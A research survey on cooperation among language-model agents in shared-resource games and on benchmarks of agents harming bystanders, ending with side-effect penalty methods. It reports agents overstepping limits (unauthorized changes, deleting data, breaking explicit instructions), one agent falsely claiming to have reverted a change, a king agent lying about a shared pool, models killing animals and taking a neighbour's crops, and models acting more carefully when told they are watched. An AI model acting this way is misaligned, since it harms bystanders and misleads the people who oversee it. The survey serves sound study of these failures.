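A lake adds time to the problem, because a fish that one agent catches today cannot breed for the others. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five agents fish in the same lake, which holds at most 100 units of fish. Whatever they leave behind doubles before the next month, up to that limit:

$$S_{t+1}=\min\big(100,\;2\,(S_t-H_t)\big)$$

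Here $S_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $H_t$ is the total catch. If fewer than 5 units remain, the stock never recovers. Starting from a full lake, the agents can take a total of 50 units a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

Whether a self-interested agent settles for 10 depends on its discount factor $\gamma$. An agent that owned the whole lake could take 50 every month, which is worth $50/(1-\gamma)$, or take all 100 at once. It would keep the lake alive if $\gamma$ was at least 0.5. If the agent instead shares the lake with four others who take 10 each, it can take 10 every month or grab the remaining 60. Restraint then pays only if

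$$\frac{10}{1-\gamma}\ge 60,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma\ge\tfrac{5}{6}.$$

The owner needs an effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, of two months to preserve the lake, and the sharer needs one of six months. An agent with $\gamma=0.75$ has a horizon of four months, so it would preserve its own lake but empty a shared one. It is equally patient in both cases, but four-fifths of the future catch it destroys in the shared lake would have gone to others.

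Even agents with unlimited patience may not save the lake. If the other four are about to empty it this month, an agent that holds back loses its share of the catch without preventing the collapse. Everyone holding back and everyone overfishing can both be equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to change its behaviour. A lake can collapse because the agents don't care about each other, because they don't look far enough ahead, or because they fail to settle on the same plan.

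### Cooperation through retaliation

Suppose the agents of two companies share a server that slows down when overloaded. If both agents limit their requests, each gets a payoff of 3 per round. If both send as many requests as they can, each gets 1. If only one of them does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round of this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets more by sending as many requests as it can, whatever the other does. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar real case, in which AI crawlers competing for training data accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

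Now let the game continue indefinitely, and let each agent hold back until the other grabs, then grab for ever after. An agent that grabs first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, so it prefers to hold back if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\gamma\ge 0.5.$$

Two entirely self-interested agents can thus keep cooperating if they are patient enough. Game theorists have proved similar results, called the folk theorems, for a wide range of repeated games. Cooperation may still never arise, because mutual grabbing is also stable at every $\gamma$. It also requires that the agents not know when the game ends. If they know which round is last, both grab in that round because no punishment can follow. Since both will grab in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment doesn't deter them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to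 every earlier round.

Retaliation also requires a victim who can hit back. Suppose the second player is a bystander who cannot respond to the agent's actions. Grabbing is then worth $5/(1-\gamma)$ and restraint $3/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent grabs at every discount factor. The plant's neighbours can sue, but people who will drink the groundwater in 2100 can do nothing to an agent that runs the plant today. A patient agent that counts only its operator's payoff therefore has no more reason to spare them than an impatient one.

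Sometimes agents harm outsiders by cooperating with each other. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, as Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Customers would be better off if the sellers were too short-sighted to sustain these prices.

Punishment is harder to target in a large group. Willis and colleagues' agents see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so an agent that retaliates against one free-rider hurts everyone. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let simple rule-following agents inspect and fine each other individually. Cooperation held while agents could impose fines and faded after the researchers disabled fines in round 15.

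### Can language models think ahead?

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues had five copies of the same language model share a fishing lake. The copies each decided how much to catch and discussed the situation between catches. Most models depleted the lake, and even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The paper attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how a catch affects the group in the long run.

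According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), agents did better after being told, in one added sentence, that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This gave all five agents both a forecast and the same number to settle on, so we can't tell from the improvement which of the two they had lacked.

Newer models replaced those long ago. van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size, and that newer models needed explicit limits less. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game in which four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size. Five of the six models in the main comparison sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run.

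Borah then made one of the four agents a king, who sees what the others have taken and may take everything left. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool survived was 73% lower than in the equal game, and 87% lower if the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. With GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, the king took 96% of what was left and the pool lasted one round.

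GPT-4o-mini could calculate the long-run effect but, as king, did not act on it. In a written test of 50 questions, it named a sustainable share every time. When asked to choose between taking more immediately and a restrained plan with a higher total payoff over several rounds, all six models chose the restrained plan in at least 92% of cases. The king's behavior didn't serve even its own interest, because all four agents together earned 42 in that game, while an average agent in the equal game earned 258.

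Two stronger models, GPT-4o and o3, behaved much more like a patient egoist. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, they took little as king until the final round, then took a large share. The prompt stated how many rounds remained, so they could identify the final round, when there was no later round to protect.

### Impatient or merely selfish?

One can separate selfishness from impatience by comparing an agent's behavior with the calculated behavior of a perfectly selfish but patient agent. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model each manage a small electricity user that has a surplus by day and a shortage by night. They can store energy privately, contribute to the reserve, cut their consumption or draw on the reserve. Each agent receives a prompt with an instruction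 to keep its own supply going and a note that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents cannot communicate and have no information about the length of the run, which is 24 rounds.

Together, the users fall 11 kilowatt-hours short each night. The agents preserved the reserve when it could regain at least that much per round. In the scarcest setting, it could regain at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, so preserving it would have required each user to give up about half a kilowatt-hour a night. In 29 of 30 runs with low reasoning effort, the agents effectively emptied the reserve instead. More than 90% of the energy they then had to draw from the public grid was drawn in the second half of the run, so they had mostly harmed their own later supply.

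The table gives the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below half full, the level at which the reserve refills fastest. A gap of 0 means no shortfall, and a gap of 1 would mean the reserve was empty throughout.

| Who decides, in the scarcest setting | Reserve gap | With high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for all four users | 0 | – |
| Four selfish optimizers, γ = 0.95 | 0 | – |
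| Four selfish optimizers, γ = 0.90 | 0.58 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Selfish optimizers with an effective horizon of 20 rounds preserve the reserve, while those with a horizon of 10 drain it about as badly as the language models did. In this setting, self-interest alone was not enough to cause the collapse. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim to have measured the models' patience. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same decline. The calculated optimizers also follow fixed rules in an endless game, so their match with the language models is only approximate.

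More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but did not help the other two. In some games, it seems to make outcomes worse. In a public-goods game, each player gets one unit to keep or put into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. With four players, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor and 2 to the group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added the option of paying to punish free-riders. According to Borah's summary, models built for reasoning free-rode more and opted out of punishing, which lowered their own and their groups' payoffs.

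Better reasoning should mostly help a model find what serves its own aim, so this result need not contradict the reasoning models' better scores at the lake. At the lake, a patient agent that expects the others to hold back serves itself by holding back too. In the public-goods game without punishment, each contribution reduces the agent's own payoff by 0.5, however far ahead it looks. This explanation fits the direction of both results, but it can't account for the reasoning models that ended up with lower payoffs themselves.

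### What a sentence about motives changes

Researchers can test whether selfishness matters by changing the agents' goals while keeping the rules and information the same. Willis and colleagues asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies in plain language and then turn them into code. Half the prompts used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic", and the other half used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. In the public-goods game, averaged over all possible behaviour of the other players, Claude's prosocial strategies contributed in 68% of cases and its selfish ones in 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini.

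Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, varied agents' motives and information separately. In Rehm's version of GovSim, five agents can write laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a month to avoid starving. In the harshest version, the lake's yield falls to 28 units a month, while five agents need 35. Foresight cannot make that harvest feed everyone, so unless the group has savings, it will lose at least one agent.

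In a separate test, Rehm showed agents the same law thousands of times. It removed one named agent from the group, sometimes the voter, and most versions of the prompt had a short note attached. In the harshest version, agents without a note accepted their own removal in 34% of votes. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Notes that explained the shortage of fish or confirmed that the rules allowed removal changed little. The agents evidently understood the situation, and their votes depended on what the prompt told them to care about. (This also makes it hard to say how selfish a model is "by nature", since one sentence can move it almost from one end of the scale to the other.)

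### Well-meaning agents that collide

Agents with a common goal can fail too. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of a model collect coloured balls as a team. A ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and the agents could not communicate. With the models' randomness switched off, the pair never finished the task. Both copies picked the same ball, drew the same conclusion from the collision and picked the same ball again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels did not specify who should take what.

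Randomness helps only a little. If $N$ agents choose independently among $K$ targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\Big(1-\frac{n}{K}\Big).$$

For two agents and eight balls this is 7/8, but for five agents and five targets it is under 4%.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to have each agent reason from the scene about how the whole team should divide the work, then take the part its role suggests. In GovSim, agents that did this had a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that had the same information but tried to predict each other's moves. At least part of what looks like greed at the lake may therefore be a failure to divide the catch. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, since an agent that plans for the whole team may also start to care more about it.

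Willis and colleagues found that prosocial strategies can do badly as a group. In a game about preventing a disaster, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute, and any further contribution is wasted. Groups made up entirely of prosocial strategies contributed too much, and mixed groups did better. In another game, 64 of Gemini's prosocial strategies shared a renewable resource and achieved only half of the possible welfare. The selfish instruction can't explain either result, because the prosocial agents had not received it.

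Communication and rules address this kind of failure directly. Communication was critical to the successes in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In Rehm's version of the lake with plenty of fish, self-written laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With too little fish, the laws raised that share only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed removing members, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the preview named the victim. A common treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents no longer had to choose whom to sacrifice.

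### Does competition favour selfish agents?

Some researchers expect natural selection to make AI agents more selfish, even if no developer wants that. Natural selection needs only variation, copying and differences in success, and AI agents have all three. Companies will copy the agents that earn the most. An agent willing to break a rule when nobody is looking has all the options of one that always follows the rules, plus a few more, so it should earn at least as much.

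Willis and colleagues simulated a version of this process. In a population of 512 users, each starts with one of the three models and either a selfish or a prosocial instruction. After every few games, each user looks at one random other user and may copy that user's setup, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoffs. Selection is gentle, since even a user with the worst possible result copies one with the best only 73% of the time. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this:

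| Game | Prosocial users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Prosocial users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

(Welfare is on a scale from the worst possible total, 0%, to the best, 100%.)

Small groups favor cooperation for two reasons. First, in the public-goods game, a contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit contributed in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Second, small groups sometimes consist entirely of prosocial agents, which then do well enough for others to copy them. If half the population is prosocial, the chance that a prosocial agent finds only others like itself is 1 in 8 in a group of 4 and about 1 in 9 quintillion in a group of 64.

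The best reply is that people still do the selecting, so selection favours whatever they reward, as when breeders turned wolves into dogs. The simulated users considered only success when copying setups, but Willis and colleagues acknowledge that real users have other preferences and may not bother to switch. A court that made users pay for the harm their agents cause would also change which setups succeed.

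This reply works best for harm that falls on the person choosing the agent. An agent that cheated its own user would lower that user's payoff, and the user would drop it once they noticed. The simulation therefore supports a narrower claim than the Darwinian argument does, namely that competition can favour agents that serve their principals at everyone else's expense. Customer choice is a weak defence against such agents, because the customers who choose them gain from them and, in a group of 64, each bear only a sixty-fourth of the damage to the common pot.

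### Agents that treat others as scenery

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the problem to how models are trained. Developers usually train a model on fixed text and against a fixed reward, then test it on fixed questions. The standard mathematics similarly assumes that the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ does not depend on the agent's policy. Once the agent is in use, people and other agents respond to it, and the probabilities change. In one of their invented examples, competing reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants have empty tables on a Friday evening. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative if developers build it this way.

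In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that treats its partner as part of a fixed environment assumes that the partner holds back with some fixed probability $q$. Grabbing then earns $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$ per round and holding back earns only $3q$, so the agent grabs whatever the values of $q$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. An agent that knows its partner will retaliate holds back when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5.

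But models trained largely in this way do cooperate in some settings, which is the strongest objection to the claim. Most of the models in Borah's equal game preserved the pool for all 12 rounds. Their training text is full of people who bargain, take revenge and keep promises, so a model can learn that others respond without playing against them. Trivedi and colleagues could answer that these test games are fixed too, since no player rewrites its strategy in response to a new model. The simulation with 512 users is closer to what they have in mind, and its large groups did end badly, but they failed because users copied selfish instructions. Better training against responsive opponents would not necessarily prevent that.

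The two-road example raises the same problem for their diagnosis. A single driver among thousands has almost no effect on what the others do, so a navigation agent that treats traffic as part of the environment predicts it correctly. The agent would still take the narrow road if it learned that the other drivers have strategies of their own, because it gives no weight to the delay it causes them.

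## Do today's AI agents avoid harm to bystanders?

Language-model agents often change or damage things that their task did not require them to touch. How they treat bystanders is less clear, because most tests measure harm to the user who gave the instruction. A navigation agent that delays other drivers or a plant agent that keeps the neighbours awake would pass nearly all of these tests.

### Changes nobody asked for

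*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and a program compares the agent's actions with the list. Apart from minor bookkeeping, any other change counts as "collateral damage", whether or not it hurts anyone. Eleven models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once. They met the user's goal in 89% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15%. The rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 26% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In about half of the runs with an unauthorized change, the change was visible outside the user's workspace, for example because the agent had emailed a customer.

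Much of the damage came from guessing. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous. One asked the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two. The system prompt told the agents to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 39% of runs. On the other tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs. Ambiguous tasks made up 22% of all runs but 57% of those with collateral damage. They also inflate the paper's finding that 12.8% of successful runs involved an unauthorized change, because an ambiguous task has no goal to meet and always counts as successful. Without them, the figure is 4.1%.

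Authorization is a poor guide to whether an agent harms bystanders. An agent that adds an unrequested comment to an internal ticket breaks the rule against unauthorized actions but probably hurts nobody. The plant agent could run its machines all night and still get a perfect score if the operator had authorized the schedule, even if this harmed bystanders.

### Tasks completed with harm done

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures whether coding agents cause damage, rather than whether they act without permission. Each of its 150 tasks has two hidden tests, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for a particular harm. In one task, the agent must write a script that appends one file to another without adding the same lines again if it is run twice. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the source file, which destroys data that the user never asked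 it to touch. Four leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, and in 58% of all tasks they completed the task but also caused the harm. That rate ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These rates don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by having a model reword ordinary tasks up to five times, until a weaker agent completed the task and did the harm. They kept only the tasks for which this worked. Human annotators judged 4 of 25 sampled tasks (16%) invalid. Even if every invalid task had counted as a harmful success, the rate among the valid ones would still be about 50%. So tasks that led a weaker agent to do harm often lead stronger agents to do it too.

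In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched in a similar way for requests that lead computer-use agents to do harm. These agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers counted actions that exposed private data, corrupted data or made a system unavailable, but excluded slips such as clicking the wrong button. One agent, asked to set up an account with restricted access, turned on password login for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

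A model reworded each of several hundred harmless requests up to ten times, keeping them realistic, until the agent did something harmful. With GPT-5 doing the rewording, Claude 4.5 Haiku did something harmful for 73% of the operating-system requests and 61% of those that involved several applications. For OpenAI's agent Operator, the figures were 82% and 68%. These results include only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the harms they checked. Most harmless requests therefore seem to have a similar wording that leads to harm, but these results don't measure how often users would happen to write one. Vague requests to clean up repeatedly led to harm because agents deleted too much.

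Evidence from real use comes mainly from user complaints. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 reports that users of 13 coding models and tools had posted on GitHub. They confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work and rated 326 of them high or critical. The most common categories, which could overlap, were breaking an explicit instruction (221 reports), destructive operations such as deleting files (134) and bypassing access controls (100). One developer had told an agent not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, then falsely claimed to have undone the change.

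The 547 reported failures don't give a failure rate, because people rarely report uneventful sessions and nobody has counted the total number of sessions. The reports probably over-represent severe failures. They probably also under-represent harm to bystanders, because the tools' users file them, and a stranger whose data an agent leaked may never learn which tool was responsible.

### An animal in the way

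An agent that empties a file may have overlooked the data in it. To distinguish an agent that overlooks harm from one that disregards it, a test has to point out the harm and offer a way to avoid it. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) does this with a simulated farm, where a model controls two tractors that bring in corn. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model can drive over the animal for no extra fuel, swerve around it, usually for 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture, which takes more. The prompt names the animal and states how much fuel each option uses. The tractors have enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without killing any animals.

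The study used rocks to check whether the models understood the task, because driving over one consumes 10 units of fuel and damages the tractor. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they evidently understood the penalties and could steer. Confusion about the controls therefore doesn't explain why a model drove over a pig.

Each model played 30 shifts with each of two briefings. The morality briefing listed three things the model's team would be scored on: crops, teamwork and an undefined "morality". The neutral briefing listed only crops and teamwork. Neither mentioned animals. The table shows how often the models drove over an animal they encountered. Its middle column gives the results with the morality briefing after the researchers removed four bullet points about operating the tractor.

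| Model | Morality scored | Morality scored, four bullet points removed | Neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 0% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 0.9–1.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 2.8–4.8% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 2.8–3.4% | 99% (reasoning off) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 3.6–4.2% | 100% |
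| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | – | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.2–99.4% | 98.8% |

Most models that reason before answering spared nearly all the animals when morality counted towards the score and killed nearly all of them when it didn't. Poor foresight can't explain the difference, because the prompt at the moment of choice was the same. When Haiku met a pig under the morality briefing, it reasoned that a moral agent would avoid harming a living creature. In the same situation under the neutral briefing, it called the pig an obstacle that it could flatten without penalty. DeepSeek, under the neutral briefing, also reasoned as an agent would if its utility function were the scoring rule. It considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, found no penalty for hitting them, and concluded that "there's no downside to driving over the pig".

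The word "morality" had little effect without reasoning, apparently because the models needed a few steps to connect it to the pig. With reasoning switched off, Haiku's kill rate under the morality briefing rose from 4.5% to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, which cannot reason at length, killed most animals under either briefing.

All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals under the morality briefing, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farm's property. If so, they spared some animals for the principal's benefit. But the models never gave this reason, and they may have classified some of the wild animals as pests.

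The one human bystander on the farm is the neighbour, whose corn grows across the fence. A model at the barn chooses its next destination from a list that includes the neighbour's crops, and every model took some of the crops. The morality briefing, which reduced the killing by more than 80 percentage points in five models, made no significant difference to the theft. Brazilek and colleagues think it matters that the models had to decide explicitly about each animal, while nobody asked them whether to steal. The models may also have taken the list as permission.

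### What is an animal worth to a model?

The prices make it possible to estimate how much weight a model gives to an animal. An agent with a fixed weight would always swerve when the detour cost less than the animal was worth to it and never when it cost more. No model behaved so neatly. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving cost 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it cost 8. Economists often describe such gradual changes by assuming that choices are partly random:

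$$P(\text{drive over})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(w-p)/\tau}}$$

Here $p$ is the extra fuel the detour takes, $w$ is the animal's value in units of fuel, and $\tau$ measures the randomness. Sonnet's two rates give $w\approx 11$ and $\tau\approx 6$. For the standard detour, which takes 2 extra units of fuel, the formula predicts a rate of 19%, the same rate Brazilek and colleagues measured when they ran Sonnet through the same provider.

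About 22% of the detours carried no penalty, and some models still drove over animals in those cases. Sonnet may nevertheless have placed some value on the animals, because the formula with $w=11$ predicts that random variation alone would make it drive over about 15% of them when the detour carried no penalty. GPT-4o mini is a clearer case of indifference, because it drove over almost everything.

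But the estimate of 11 depends heavily on the briefing. Its four bullet points about operating the tractor never mentioned animals, although according to one, anything in the tractor's path except a rock "gets flattened" for free. Without the bullet points, Sonnet's rate at the standard price fell to about 3%. Assuming $\tau$ stayed the same, the estimated value of an animal rose to about 24. The researchers tried neutral text of the same length on Gemini, and it did not have the same effect, so the cause was the bullet points' content. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that operating instructions lead a model to act as a driver following a machine's rules.

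Fuel use is also a questionable measure of how much a model values animals. The models were scored on deliveries, and no tractor ever ran out of fuel. A model that took this into account could swerve without really lowering its score, so even a tiny concern for animals might look like a willingness to give up 8 units of fuel.

### Loyalty to the principal

Other researchers worry about the opposite fault, that an agent that tries to help whoever it is talking to may betray the person it represents, its principal. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in conversations with an outsider whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In one test, the agent is selling a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but wants to keep this secret, and the buyer asks for the lowest price. "Harm" in this benchmark means failing the principal by revealing a secret,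 giving in to pressure or refusing the principal's legitimate requests. Nine models failed in at most 20% of cases. Three failed in 54 to 75%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, likewise treat loyalty as control over information. They report that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental. To make small models more discreet, they trained them with the reward

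$$R=U-0.5\,L,$$

where $U$ measures progress on the principal's task and $L$ is the share of the principal's sensitive information that the other party can work out, weighted by severity. This reduced leakage in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points.

Neither term of this reward measures what happens to the other party. That is usually fine in a negotiation, where both sides expect some secrecy and the buyer can walk away. But suppose the car has faulty brakes, which the owner also wants to keep secret. If the agent says nothing, it protects its principal's information but puts the buyer and anyone crossing the road at risk. Huang and colleagues state that legal and safety obligations take precedence over loyalty, but the reward has no term for those obligations.

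Loyalty and regard for others don't always conflict. Li and Shi's benchmark includes cases in which the agent has to protect a third party's confidentiality, for example by not naming the witnesses to an incident. An agent can also keep the owner's lowest price secret and still tell the buyer about the brakes. A high loyalty score doesn't show whether the agent would tell the buyer. A test of that would need cases in which the principal gains by harming an outsider, and would have to count both the gain and the harm.

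### Why do agents do harm?

Poor foresight explains some of the harm. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's reports, an agent set up an expensive cloud database without checking prices, and the developer got a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. If poor foresight were the main problem, more capable models should do much less harm, but the evidence for that is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 drove over only 0.6% of animals in a separate HarvestBench experiment that scored morality, yet it did worst of the four agents that Chen and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best harvester on the farm, killed every animal it met under the neutral briefing.

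Unclear authority matters more in office work. In SABench, adding a policy that required confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71% in three models, but it also reduced the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that stops making unauthorized changes once it has to ask was probably unsure of its permission or too eager to finish, rather than indifferent to the people affected. Unclear authority can't explain the 221 reports in which agents broke an explicit instruction. Some of those agents may have forgotten the instruction, since Al Hasan and Biswas also found 89 reports of agents forgetting the context or constraints of their work.

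Test artefacts can distort results in either direction. A model that recognizes a simulation may do no wrong by driving a tractor over a pig, since no real animal suffers. It might also spare the pig because it suspects that it is being watched. Brazilek and colleagues tested the effect of such awareness with the morality briefing. When they told Sonnet that it was taking part in an evaluation, its rate of harming animals fell from 19% to 10%, while Haiku's hardly changed. When they told both models that the treatment of animals would affect the score, both rates fell below 1%. The models had probably not guessed what the test measured, or telling them would have made little difference.

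Narrow values most naturally explain the results under the neutral briefing, where models that knew about the animal, the price and the way round it drove on anyway. But those values may come from the briefing as much as from the model.

### Can these tests reveal a utility function?

At least three utility functions fit the HarvestBench results. The model may care about animals but consider them only when reminded of morality. It may care about its score and infer that "morality" includes sparing animals. Or it may try to do what whoever wrote the briefing wants, and take the neutral briefing as a sign that they want corn. Under all three, the model would spare the pig when the briefing mentions morality and kill it when the briefing is neutral.

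To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to vary the reminder, the score and the principal's wishes separately. They could tell a model that the farmer loves animals but that the score counts only crops. A model that pursues its score would still drive on, while one that serves the farmer would swerve. If the farmer instead wanted the animals dead and the score ignored them, only a model that cared about the animals themselves would have a reason to take the detour. Højmark and colleagues separated two of these motives in a coding task by setting the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership.

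A model may also have no single utility function. A fixed function would give a pig's death the same utility whatever the prompt. If the utility instead depends on the prompt, we can infer little about one prompt from a result obtained with another. Rehm's fishing agents were just as changeable, since a one-sentence note altered their votes. We can learn even less about values from the other benchmarks, because they record what an agent did to a file or an inbox without varying how much the agent had to give up to avoid doing it.

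The HarvestBench result for the neutral briefing is probably the most relevant to how the plant agent would treat its neighbours. An operator's prompt is likely to contain many instructions about machines, tariffs and deadlines, and it may not mention morality.

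## Can a penalty for side effects make an agent careful?

A designer can't prevent all the damage an agent might do by listing what is forbidden, because each action has many effects and nobody can write a penalty for every bad one. For example, a designer may tell a factory robot not to break the conveyor belt or injure workers but forget about spilled paint. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compares this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research.

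Several researchers have therefore tried to penalize change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds a robot would save by walking into a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Such a reward also depends on attributes the designer forgot to name, whereas the theorem on omitted attributes assumes that a proxy does not.

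In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as getting an agent to do its task and "do nothing else", which they find hard to turn into a formula.

### Four ways to measure change

In an early paper, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed a penalty that grows as features of the world move away from a baseline, which is the world as it would have been if nobody had ever switched the AI on. But the size of a change does not reliably indicate how much damage it does. A robot that pushes a crate one square along a wall can push it back. If it pushes the crate the same distance into a corner, it may never get it out.

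Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts lost possibilities instead:

$$d(x;x')=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(x';y)-R(x;y),\,0\big)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $x'$ is the baseline, and $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. $R$ is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The sum runs over all $M$ possible states $y$, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. The crate in the corner gets a larger penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state with the crate elsewhere.

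A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues rejected this penalty because it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes the two, though not by much. If a robot can break vases but not mend them, each broken vase halves the number of vase arrangements it can still reach. The first vase therefore adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4, and the other ninety-eight together add less than 1/4.

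Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. In the version from 2020, their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. There are $n$ auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent is penalized for changing how well it could pursue these goals, although it never pursues them, and the weight $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

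Suppose that breaking a vase earns the agent a reward of 2, and that the only auxiliary task, selling the vase, falls in value from 10 to 4. Breaking the vase is then worth $2-6\lambda$ and leaving it alone is worth 0, so the agent refrains once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. (The 2019 version divides the penalty by the value under inaction, here 10, which raises the threshold to 10/3.) The threshold also depends on the other auxiliary tasks. If there are thirty tasks and only one involves the vase, the average change is 0.2 instead of 6, and $\lambda$ has to exceed 10.

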